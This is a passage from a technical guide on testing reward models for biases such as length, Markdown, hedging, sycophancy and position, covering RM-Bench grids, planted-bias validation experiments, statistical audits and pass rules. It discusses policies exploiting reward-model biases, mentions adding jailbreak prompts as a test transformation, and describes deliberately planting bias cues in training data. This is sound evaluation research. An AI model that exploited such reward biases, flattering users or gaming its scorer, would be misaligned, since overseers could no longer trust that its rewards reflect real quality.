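With the checklist, the judge had to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and causal claim. Without it, DeepSeek approved one rewrite and called its shift from "often" to "always" "minor". A builder should therefore not ask only whether two versions mean the same thing. Kaliutau did not test the checklist on full paraphrases that preserved the meaning, so it may also reject some good rewrites. The rewriter had instructions to keep every other claim, but a review of 24 of the rewrites found a possible further change of meaning in 20.

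A rewrite that preserves the content may still change cues other than the target, so the builder can measure every cue on the list in both versions. If the jargon versions are also 30% longer, the builder should rewrite them to equal length or report the result as an effect of both jargon and length. The builder should also count failed rewrites by feature and direction before dropping them, because the answers that are easy to rewrite may not be typical.

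Rewriting a response will have some side effects that no checklist covers. *VoirDire* (2026), which proposes a way to combine the verdicts of several language-model judges, treats the difference between two versions as the sum of the intended change, accidental changes to quality, other effects of rewriting, and noise. Checks should keep the unintended effects small relative to the intended change, but need not remove them all. One way to estimate their size is to paraphrase answers without changing the target feature, a baseline that *Compared to What?* (2026) uses for similar experiments on prompts. If plain paraphrasing typically moves a reward model's scores by 0.5 points, a shift of 0.6 points in a single pair after adding jargon is weak evidence that the model rewards jargon.

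## Crossing style with correctness in a full grid

The four versions of the leftover-rice answer crossed length with correctness. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) crosses style with correctness for 1,327 prompts, using three styles instead of two lengths. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer comes in a concise version, a detailed plain-text version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

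### How RM-Bench makes its answers

GPT-4o wrote almost all the answers, right and wrong, so a reward model cannot pick the correct one by recognising a stronger author. The source of the wrong answer depends on the subject.

| Subject | Prompts | Wrong answer | Average tokens in the correct answer (concise / detailed / Markdown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | GPT-4o inserts a factual error into its own correct answer, and people check both | 40 / 351 / 423 |
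| Mathematics | 529 | A sampled solution that misses the known result | 319 / 500 / 720 |
| Code | 228 | A sampled program that fails its unit tests | 503 / 628 / 664 |
| Safety | 441 | A refusal of a harmless request, or a harmful reply to a dangerous one | 25 / 172 / 385 |

The harmful replies are the exception to shared authorship, because an uncensored Llama model wrote them.

By default, GPT-4o gives detailed answers with Markdown. The researchers had it remove the formatting to produce the plain version, then summarise the plain version to produce the concise one. The plainer answer in a comparison has therefore been rewritten more times, and any quality lost in rewriting will look like the reward model's bias towards elaborate style.

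The contrast in style also varies by subject. The Markdown version is over ten times as long as the concise one in chat, but only 1.3 times as long in code.

### Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy

Comparing each correct version with each wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt.

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
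| **Correct: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Number the styles 1 to 3 from concise to Markdown, and let a_ij be the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the correct answer in style i above the wrong answer in style j. Then

Easy = (a₂₁ + a₃₁ + a₃₂) / 3

Normal = (a₁₁ + a₂₂ + a₃₃) / 3

Hard = (a₁₂ + a₁₃ + a₂₃) / 3.

Easy comparisons are aligned pairs, Hard comparisons are reversed pairs, and Normal comparisons are tied on style. The overall score is the mean of the scores on these three types. The official scoring gives the four subjects equal weight, so the 129 chat prompts count as much as the 529 in mathematics. A scorer that judges only by style, and guesses when the styles match, gets 50% overall.

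Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three one-sentence answers about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 points. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer then raised its score to 4.66.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

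Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best overall of nearly 40 reward models tested in 2024, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Its Hard score was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Thirteen of the 20 leading models scored below 50% on Hard.

Scores have since risen a great deal. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents reward models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. The best standard version scored 86.5% on Hard, and an experimental "40M" version, trained on additional pairs with corrected labels, scored 93.5%. Other systems reason in writing before giving a verdict, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports 87.4% on Hard for one with 8 billion parameters. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose language models as judges on 500 RM-Bench prompts, and GPT-6 Astra scored 90.1% on Hard. Newer systems do not always score higher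 than older ones, as *Skill-RM* (2026) lists an overall score of 91.5% for its best system and 92.8% for the standard Skywork model from 2025.

A Hard score combines two things, how well the model detects errors and how much it rewards style. A rough calculation separates them. Suppose that when styles match, the correct answer's lead varies from prompt to prompt along a normal curve with mean m and standard deviation 1, and that the more elaborate answer always gets a bonus s. Then

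Easy = Φ(m + s), Normal = Φ(m), Hard = Φ(m − s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Solving for the bonus gives

s = ½ [Φ⁻¹(Easy) − Φ⁻¹(Hard)].

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style bonus s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.66 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% | 0.66 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 0.44 |
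| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 0.39 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 0.23 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B (reasons first) | 91.7% | 87.3% | 76.1% | 0.34 |
| F/S-RM-Qwen3-8B (reasons first) | 89.5% | 87.8% | 87.4% | 0.05 |
| JEV (fast judge, 500 prompts) | 89.4% | 85.4% | 76.6% | 0.26 |
| GPT-6 Astra (judge, 500 prompts) | 90.3% | 91.8% | 90.1% | 0.01 |

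The standard Llama-based successor to the 2024 Skywork model improves on it mostly by detecting errors better. If the successor had kept the old bonus of 0.66, its Normal accuracy of 95.0% would still imply about 84% on Hard. If the older model had reduced its bonus to 0.39 and changed nothing else, it would have reached about 61% on Hard.

Ranking by Hard score therefore differs from ranking by bias. The experimental Skywork model scores higher than GPT-6 on Hard, but its verdicts depend more on style, which a policy could exploit. A high Hard score is also weak evidence of how a model handles cues outside the grid. The standard Llama-based model, for example, appears to be the one that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found to favor triple spaces and invented details.

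### Reading Hard accuracy next to Easy accuracy

SOLAR-10.7B, a chat model that Liu and colleagues used as a reward model, had the best Hard score of the 20 leading models in 2024, at 69.4% compared with 56.1% for the next best. It would therefore have ranked first on a test made only of reversed pairs. But it scored only 57.5% on Easy and 67.6% on Normal, and came 14th overall. Its style bonus is −0.16, meaning it tended to score plainer answers higher.

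The same problem arises when developers use Hard accuracy to judge a bias correction. *SteerRM* suppresses the parts of a reward model's internal state that respond to Markdown. This raised Hard accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models and roughly preserved overall accuracy. When Hard accuracy rises and overall accuracy stays level, accuracy must fall elsewhere, usually on Easy. Some of that loss is harmless, because a reward model that stops rewarding style will misjudge the Easy pairs it got right only because of style.

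In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) show how to tell a harmless loss from a harmful one. They estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change a reward model's losses on the three RM-Bench splits. They then retrained the model with weights chosen to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Part of RM-Bench | Easy | Normal | Hard |
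|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

The correction worked in chat, where Easy and Hard accuracy became nearly equal and Normal accuracy did not fall. It went too far on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where Normal accuracy fell by 17 points, which a change in the style bonus alone would not cause. The correct answer to these requests is a full reply and the wrong one is a refusal, which is usually shorter, so a reward model that has learned to penalise length starts to favour refusals. Neither result is visible in the overall score, which moved by only 0.4 points.

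The problem was different on code, where normal accuracy was close to chance. The reward model could barely detect the errors, and style decided most of the other comparisons. Its Hard score of 29% therefore doesn't mean that it preferred faulty programs.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting the training pairs by length alone. Hard accuracy then ended above Easy accuracy, a sign of overcorrection, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell much further than with their own method. They used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the result, so the 14-point gain on Hard does not come from an independent test. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, which they consulted only when choosing settings, fell by 1.4 points.

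### Newer reward models that penalise length

Overcorrection also appears in reward models that developers released as improvements. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems. For each problem, the researchers had a small Llama model make 100 attempts, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same Llama model then expanded each correct solution to about 477 words without changing its result. The researchers compared the incorrect solution with both the original and expanded versions of the correct one.

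| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats incorrect | Verbose correct answer beats incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The oldest model could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers when their lengths were similar, but it chose the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer was longer. The four newer models were 8 to 25 points less accurate when the correct answer was longer. Fein and colleagues attribute this drop to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers.

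This grid is incomplete because it has no verbose version of the incorrect answer, so it allows a matched comparison and an aligned one but not a reversed one. Here the aligned pairs exposed a fault that reversed pairs alone would probably have missed.

The results seem to conflict with RM-Bench, where all three Skywork models do better on Easy than on Hard. Reward may rise with length up to a point and then fall, roughly as Zhao and colleagues found, which would explain both results. The long answers in RM-Bench are what GPT-4o naturally writes, whereas those in the GSM8K test are complete solutions with padding added. Alternatively, the small Llama model may have introduced mistakes or clumsy phrasing when it expanded the solutions. Only the verbose answers are rewrites, so the test cannot separate a penalty for length from a penalty for poor rewriting. A third version, expanded and then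 shortened again as in RATE, would help distinguish the two.

The researchers also computed the direction in each model's internal state that separates verbose from concise correct answers, and removed it. After the removal, the AllenAI model's accuracy on verbose answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, so almost all its apparent skill on these problems had come from length.

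### Hedging, agreement, position and authorship

*One Bias After Another* applies similar comparisons to other cues. For hedging, Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. A good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and finally a direct wrong one. But hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy against a direct wrong answer by 22.6 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 9 points for DeBERTa to 31 for the smallest Skywork model. On multiple-choice versions of the GSM8K problems, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the hedged correct answer higher only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, the four newer models scored the hedged one higher in fewer than 6% of these problems.

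To measure sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions that a reward model got right unaided, then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. The test is aligned if the suggested answer is correct and reversed if it is wrong.

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is right | Agrees when the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 84.0% | 43.1% |
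| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 95.9% | 23.7% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 99.6% | 58.3% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 89.3% | 30.8% |

The AllenAI model is nearly perfect on the aligned test and wrong more often than right on the reversed one. The Llama-based Skywork model also lost about a tenth of its correct answers when the user suggested the correct answer, so a suggestion can change a ranking without moving it towards the user's view. Removing a single internal direction could not reduce agreement with wrong users here without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

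To test position bias, they listed the possible answers in the prompt and moved the correct one. DeBERTa favoured options at the end of the list, and the newer models mostly favoured those at the start. The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. For the Llama-based Skywork model, moving the correct option from first to last changed accuracy by 24.3 points on GSM8K but only 1.8 points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. A builder who checks for position bias on only one dataset may miss a large bias on another.

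The evidence on authorship is weaker. The researchers measured how much more probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model than under a panel of nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models, which account for about 4–16% of the variation in reward ranks. The researchers did not hold answer quality fixed, so a reward model could show such a correlation because some language models write better answers.

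### Changes that should leave the ranking alone

A grid tests only the styles its builder included. reWordBench covers a wider range by applying 28 transformations to pairs from RewardBench and checking whether reward models still rank them correctly. Wu and colleagues divide the transformations into three types:

- Controlled changes follow a template, such as ten quotation marks on each side of a text or extra spaces around punctuation.
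- Naturalistic changes imitate noisy input. They include paraphrases, typing errors, repeated translation into Spanish and back, and conversion to speech and back.
- Domain-targeted changes apply to code, mathematics or safety. One shortens the variable names in both programs, and another adds a jailbreak prompt to a harmful request.

Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, and every type of change reduced accuracy, in many cases to below chance. Of the seven models that output scores, the one most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead after 18 of the 28 transformations. The researchers also trained their own reward model in the standard way and broke down its results by subject.

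| RewardBench category | Original pairs | Transformed pairs | Drop from paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points |

Some of the transformations are reversals. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the format reveals which answer is correct, swapping the LaTeX boxes and the headings turns a fully aligned test into a fully reversed one. In one case, accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. Another transformation labels each line of the correct program "bad" and each line of the wrong one "good".

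Most of the others change both answers in the same way, and these detect a fault that RM-Bench cannot. A reward model could score equally well on Easy, Normal and Hard, yet change its ranking when the user makes a typing error or rephrases the question. The transformed pairs also keep their original labels, so the method extends to open-ended chat without new judgements of correctness.

However, it can miss a stable bias. A scorer that always picks the longer answer will usually keep its ranking when the same quotation marks are added to both answers, so its accuracy will hardly drop, even if it was already poor. The naturalistic changes can also alter the meaning. Deleting a random word may remove a "not", and a typing error may change a number, so part of the measured drop may come from labels that are no longer correct.

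### The grid needs answers that someone can check

A Hard comparison is fair only if the concise correct answer is better than the elaborate wrong one. This holds in RM-Bench because unit tests, known results or human fact-checkers establish which answer is correct. Liu and colleagues also removed 286 chat prompts that did not depend on factual knowledge, such as "How are you feeling today?" Fein and colleagues likewise took most of their measurements on questions with a known answer, and they note that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing.

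The main difficulty is making the concise version. In chat, shortening cuts the correct answer from about 350 tokens to 40. This loses little when the question is about a date, but for advice on a job application, the cut may remove most of what the user needed. A detailed answer with one small error could then be better than the concise correct one. Summarising a wrong answer can also remove the sentence that contained the error, so the shortened versions need their own check.

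This affects normal comparisons less because both answers lose similar amounts of detail. To use the rest of the grid for open-ended prompts, a builder would need to have people re-judge the six comparisons between different styles, then drop those in which the supposedly worse answer wins.

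## Checking the test and setting a pass mark

A test can still miss the bias it targets. The worse answers may have too little of the cue, or the differences in quality may be so large that quality decides every comparison. A builder can check for this by running the test on a reward model that was deliberately given the bias. If that model scores no lower than an unbiased copy, the test is not sensitive enough, and a good score from any other reward model is weak evidence that it lacks the bias.

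### Planting a bias in a reward model

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a cue that has nothing to do with quality, such as the opening words "Yes, you are right."
2. Add it mostly to the better answers in a preference dataset, and train a reward model on the result.
3. Train a control in the same way, but with the cue equally common in better and worse answers.
4. Score both models on pairs in which the cue is rarer in the better answers or appears only in the worse ones.

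Since at least 2023, researchers have trained reward models on data where two features agree and tested them on data where the features disagree. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues built 69 shifts between training and test data and collected the 15 hardest in the GENIES benchmark. They found that reward models did not learn by default to judge whether an answer follows the instruction, and instead favoured personas that resemble internet text. A planted phrase is a much narrower cue, but the builder can set exactly how well it predicts the label.

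Ng and colleagues used a planted phrase to test CARD, a training method based on their proof about hidden factors. Their prompts contain a question and the user's guess at the answer. In the training data, "Yes, you are right." opened the better answer in 80% of the prompts where the user was right, and the worse answer in 20% of those where the user was wrong. In the test data, they varied the 80% figure between 10% and 80%. If users are right half the time, a scorer that uses only the phrase gets 65% of the training pairs right, but only 30% of the test pairs at the lowest frequency. At the frequency where it did worst, an ordinary reward model scored 47%, about the same as random scores (49%), while CARD scored 63%. The ordinary model was a small network on top of BERT, so these figures are weak evidence of how easily a modern reward model picks up such a phrase.

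Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, used the same phrase with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They varied the share of training pairs containing the phrase and how often it appeared in the better answer. They then measured accuracy on test pairs before and after adding the phrase to the worse answers. The table shows how many points of accuracy an ordinary reward model gained or lost.

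| Training pairs with the phrase | On the better answer in 70% of them | On the better answer in 50% | On the better answer in 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2.1 | −0.8 | +5.5 |
| 40% | −1.8 | −2.2 | +2.9 |
| 80% | −6.7 | −1.0 | +8.4 |

The middle column is the control, since the phrase carried no information there. Accuracy in that column fell by up to 2.2 points, so the only loss that clearly stands out is the drop from 86.4% to 79.7% at the heaviest planting in the 70% column. The right-hand column checks the direction of the effect. These models had learned that the phrase marks a worse answer, so adding it to the worse answers made the test easier for them.

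The planting was weak compared with the other evidence in the answers. Even with the heaviest planting, a scorer that read only the phrase would get 66% of the training pairs right, far fewer than the reward model could rank from their content. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger cue, adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the better answers and 20% of the worse ones, so the phrase alone predicts 80% of the labels. On dialogue data, an ordinary reward model trained without the phrase scored 70.6%. A model trained with it scored 59.2% on test pairs where 30% of both the better and the worse answers had the phrase.

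The phrase was uninformative at test rather than reversed, so this 11.4-point drop does not measure reliance on it. If each test answer received the phrase independently, exactly one answer would have it in 42% of pairs, and that would be the better answer half the time. A reward model that always followed the phrase in those pairs, and was otherwise as accurate as before, would still score about 62%. The measured score is lower, so the planting must also have made the model worse at judging quality. Yang and colleagues started from a language model already trained to write the phrase, which may have contributed to this decline. Testing once with the phrase only on worse answers and once without the phrase would separate reliance on the phrase from the decline in judging quality.

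A reward model can learn a strong bias from a very small share of its training pairs if nothing else explains their labels. Li and colleagues added pairs in which the two answers had the same content and the formatted one was marked as better. Pairs with bold text made up 0.7% of the training data and pairs with lists 1.4%. The resulting reward model preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. A model trained without those pairs preferred each close to 50% of the time. The same bias might barely show in reversed pairs, where the answers also differ in quality.

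The model trained without the formatted pairs was also 4 to 8 points less accurate in every category of RewardBench. Li and colleagues attribute this to the filtering, but the loss is surprisingly large for removing about 2% of the data, and some of it could be variation between training runs. A builder should therefore train several planted models and several controls, with different random seeds.

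Planting a fault can also fail. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, planted four kinds of fault in language models and excluded the runs in which the fault had not taken hold. A builder validating a reversed test needs the same check, but has to use a measure other than the reversed test itself, because discarding every planted model that passes the test would make it look perfect. For a planted phrase, the builder can use counterfactual pairs with and without the phrase.

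### Planting a subtler cue

A planted phrase has the same wording and position every time, while real flattery varies in wording and strength and often comes with other features, such as a warm tone or extra length. Detecting the phrase shows that the test's labels and scoring are the right way round, but the test could still miss a preference for subtle flattery.

Selecting the training data can produce a more realistic cue because it uses variation already in the text. Ng and colleagues did this with shoe reviews, where the two "answers" were the words "positive" and "negative". In training, positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The researchers weakened and then reversed this link at test. The ordinary reward model's accuracy fell to 31% at worst, much lower than with the planted phrase, while CARD's fell to 60%.

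Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, did something similar with restaurant reviews scored from 0 to 4. In their training set, reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The test set reversed the link. They used a language model fine-tuned to predict the score, not a reward model, but the logic of the test is the same. Training on the biased reviews gave lower accuracy than training on reviews without the link. Accuracy mostly recovered when the training prompts told the model to give higher scores to reviews about ambience, apparently because this made it less necessary for the model to learn the bias itself. The test therefore responded both to adding the bias and to reducing it.

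The reviews had tags naming the topics they mentioned, which made the cue easier to learn. A second experiment used food as the cue and had no tags. A builder can make a similar series for length by sampling training pairs so that the longer answer is better in 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of them. If the test works, accuracy on reversed pairs should rise steadily as that share falls. The smallest difference the test can reliably detect is worth publishing with it. This method still covers only cues that the builder can measure well enough to select on.

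### How many pairs each group needs

An accuracy p measured on n independent pairs has a 95% margin of about

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 9.8 points with 100 pairs, and quadrupling the pairs to 400 halves it to 4.9. A reward model that scores 45% on 100 reversed pairs may therefore have a true accuracy above or below chance.

The formula assumes independent pairs, but pairs made from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If a grid gives three reversed comparisons per prompt and results within a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, 300 comparisons from 100 prompts give as much information as 150 independent ones. Adding prompts is therefore usually better than adding versions of the same answers.

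Shared prompts do help measure the gap between aligned and reversed accuracy more precisely. Suppose 400 prompts each supply one aligned and one reversed pair, and a reward model gets 86% of the aligned pairs and 80% of the reversed pairs right. If the pairs came from unrelated prompts, the margin of error on the 6-point gap would be 5.2 points. Now suppose the model gets only the aligned pair right on 12% of the shared prompts and only the reversed pair right on 6%. Only these prompts affect the gap, and the margin falls to 4.1 points.

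Reporting the worst of several groups biases the result downward. If a reward model's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten groups of 100 pairs, each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 4 points. The lowest of ten independent normal values is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest measured accuracy will average about 80 − 1.54 × 4 = 74%. If the pass mark were a measured 75% in every group, this model would fail about 60% of the time. With 400 pairs in each group, the lowest measured accuracy would average 77%, and the model would fail about 6% of the time.

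The worst group also looks worse as the builder adds groups, even if the reward model stays the same. Worst-group accuracies from tests with different numbers or sizes of groups are therefore not directly comparable.

### Reward Auditor

Accuracy changes only when a ranking flips. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, measure the reward model's confidence instead, which is the Bradley–Terry probability that the better answer wins. If the better answer's lead shrinks from 2 points to 0.5, the ranking stays correct but confidence falls from 88% to 62%. Their method tests whether a particular change, such as adding typing errors to the prompt, lowers confidence systematically:

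1. For each of N pairs, calculate the confidence before and after the change, and subtract to get the drop, Δ.
2. Calculate t = mean(Δ) / (SD(Δ) / √N), where SD is the standard deviation.
3. Randomly reverse the sign of each drop and calculate t again. Repeat this B times.
4. Count the cases, c, in which the shuffled t is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1).
5. Calculate the effect size, d = mean(Δ) / SD(Δ).

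The third step is a paired permutation test. If the change does no systematic harm, a drop in confidence should be as likely as a rise of the same size, so the shuffled values show how large t can get by chance. Comparing each pair with itself removes variation caused by some pairs being harder than others.

A reward model fails if the p-value is below the chosen significance level and the effect size, d, is above a tolerance, m. Both conditions are necessary because t equals d × √N, so smaller effects become significant as the number of pairs, N, grows. At the 5% level, an effect size of about 0.15 is significant with 129 pairs, while about 0.02 is enough with 5,000.

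Zang and colleagues apply ten changes, and ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. They therefore use a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged changes. The standard procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 5% × (its rank) / 10, and flags that result and all those before it. If the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.03 and the rest are above 0.05, it flags four, because 0.019 is below its limit of 0.02 but 0.03 is above its limit of 0.025. Their version loosens the limits for groups of changes in which real effects seem more common.

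They audited 26 reward models on RM-Bench. The table shows how many had a significant drop in confidence on the chat pairs.

| Change to the prompt | Models | Change to the answers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks or other emphasis | 2 | Longer, more detailed version | 4 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | 3 | Markdown formatting | 9 |
| Random username added | 12 | Synonyms for key words | 20 |
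| Random web link added | 13 | Translation | 22 |
| Typing errors | 11 | Translation with Markdown | 11 |

Twenty-two models had at least one significant drop, and 15 had drops from both kinds of change. (Zang and colleagues put the second figure at 21, which does not match their detailed results.) SOLAR-10.7B, which had led RM-Bench's original Hard ranking, showed the largest effects of length (0.77) and Markdown (0.91). The high count for synonyms may partly reflect damaged test pairs. The correct and wrong chat answers in RM-Bench can differ by a single word, and a loose synonym can blur that difference.

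The audit found fewer problems on mathematics and code than on chat and safety. Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are more robust in objective subjects. Some of the models may also have had little confidence to lose. A reward model that cannot tell a correct program from a faulty one has confidence near 50% both before and after the change, so it passes the audit. Confidence also depends on the scale of the scores. A fall in the lead from 8 points to 5 lowers confidence by less than one percentage point, whereas a fall from 2 to 1 lowers it by 15 percentage points. The method needs continuous scores, so it is less suitable for judges that only name a winner.

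Like reWordBench, the audit can miss a stable bias when it makes the same change to both answers. To adapt the method to reversed tests, a builder can use the aligned pair as the "before" version and a reversed pair from the same prompt as the "after" version. The drop in confidence then measures the effect of reversing the cue, and the permutation test stays the same.

Choosing m is harder. Zang and colleagues define suitability as a limit on the average drop in confidence, but their decision rule compares m with the effect size, which is measured in standard deviations. An average drop of 3 percentage points with a standard deviation of 10 gives an effect size of 0.3, and so does a drop of 9 with a standard deviation of 30. They say that m has no universal value and leave the choice to the user. In their own experiment with trained policies, they set m to the largest effect size that was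 not significant among ten reward models. That value depends on the sample size and on which models are compared, so a developer could not have fixed it in advance.

### A pass rule fixed in advance

A workable rule has four parts, which the builder writes down before scoring any candidate. The figures here are examples.

- **Floor:** accuracy in every reversed group is above 70%.
- **Gap:** aligned and reversed accuracy differ by less than 10 points in either direction.
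- **Margin:** the data must show both of these with 95% confidence, so a measured accuracy of 71% is not enough.
- **Sealed portion:** the final decision uses pairs that nobody has used to train, tune or choose a reward model.

The table shows what the floor and margin require together. The last column assumes ten independent groups.

| Pairs in each group | Measured accuracy needed | Chance that a model with 80% true accuracy in every group passes all ten |
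|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 5% |
| 200 | 76% | 49% |
| 400 | 74% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 72.5% | Over 99% |

A reward model must pass in every group, so one whose true accuracy is 70% or lower in any group has at most about a 5% chance of passing the test. The builder therefore does not need to correct for the number of groups to prevent false passes. However, extra groups make a good model more likely to fail, and with 100 pairs in each group, nearly all good models would fail.

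The limit on the gap applies in both directions so that it also catches reward models that penalise length. With 400 unrelated pairs of each kind and accuracy near 80%, the measured gap must be within about 5 points to show that the true gap is under 10. The limit makes most sense for aligned and reversed pairs built from the same answers, because the gap between pairs selected from existing data may also reflect differences in difficulty or wrong labels.

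Planted models can help to set the floor, which should fail the biased models and pass their controls. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the most heavily planted model scored 79.7% when the phrase was on the worse answers, and its control scored 85.3%. With 400 test pairs, a simple cut-off at 82.5% would wrongly pass the biased model about 8% of the time and wrongly fail the control about 6% of the time. With 100 pairs, both errors would occur more than 20% of the time. A floor of 70% would pass both models, so it would not detect a bias of this size.

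The sealed portion helps prevent a developer from choosing a version that scored well by chance. Suppose a developer compares 20 versions of a reward model on 400 reversed pairs, and each has a true accuracy of 70%. If their measurement errors are independent, the best version will score about 74.3% on average, which is enough to pass, but it will average only 70% on fresh pairs. Real versions tend to make the same mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it grows with every round of tuning.

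The builder should split the data by prompt when setting aside the sealed portion, so that two edited versions of one answer never end up on opposite sides of the split. If the rewriting method also produced training data, the sealed portion should come from a different method. Developers should learn only whether the model passed or failed on the sealed portion, because detailed scores would let them tune against it. After a few failed attempts, the sealed pairs are no longer a fresh test and need replacing.

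Some results will be inconclusive, with the floor inside the margin. Collecting more pairs is reasonable if the plan allows for it, but adding pairs until the model passes is not. Checking at the 5% level both halfway through and at the end raises the chance of a false pass to about 8%, unless the builder makes both checks stricter.

### Should the threshold be absolute?

The main argument for a hard threshold is that it limits motivated reasoning. A team that has spent weeks on a reward model can nearly always find a reason to excuse a bad score on one group, such as doubtful labels. Some of those reasons will be valid, but the team should raise them before anyone knows which model they would help to pass. A fixed rule also lets an outsider check whether the team followed it.

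However, any particular pass mark is partly arbitrary. There is no important difference between 69% and 71%, yet one fails and the other passes. Using the same floor for every group also doesn't account for how serious the errors are. Ranking a harmful reply above a refusal in 25% of pairs is more serious than preferring an unnecessary list in 35%. A threshold gives developers a reason to train for the test, and a reward model can improve on the listed cues while getting worse on others. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of score differences, which affects how strongly a policy will exploit a bias.

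Most of these objections are reasons to choose the numbers more carefully, with stricter floors for safety groups and score gaps reported next to accuracy. The pass mark would still be arbitrary, but so would a judgement made after seeing the results, which is also harder to inspect. A sensible compromise is to keep a failing reward model out of training until the team has fixed it or shown that the test was wrong, and to treat a pass only as permission to try the reward model with a policy. If the test was wrong, the team corrects it and rescores every candidate.

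## What a test set for open-ended answers costs

When answers are checkable, a program can label the pairs in a reversed test. For advice, essays and other open-ended tasks, people have to read both answers, and many of the pairs they read prove unusable. Most of the cost is their reading time.

### The formula and a worked budget

Call a pair that the builder has made or selected but not yet checked a candidate. Then

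cost = (pairs needed ÷ share of candidates that survive checking) × (generation cost + judgements per candidate × cost per judgement).

Suppose the builder needs 400 reversed pairs, a quarter of candidates survive, and three people judge each candidate for three minutes each. The builder then needs 1,600 candidates and 4,800 judgements, which take 240 hours in total, or six weeks of full-time work. All these inputs are assumptions, and the survival rate is the hardest to guess.

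In their 2025 study, Bharadwaj and colleagues paid online workers $1.00 per judgement, which they estimated at $15 an hour. At that hourly rate, 240 hours of work, which assumes three minutes per judgement, would cost $3,600. Their pay implies four minutes per judgement, which would raise the total to 320 hours and $4,800. Neither figure includes platform fees or the builder's own time.

Generating the rewrites adds little to the cost. Reber and colleagues paid about a tenth of a cent per rewritten film review. Rewriting 1,600 candidates four times each would cost less than $80, even at ten times that price.

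| Survival rate | Candidates | Judgements | Hours | Cost at $15 an hour |
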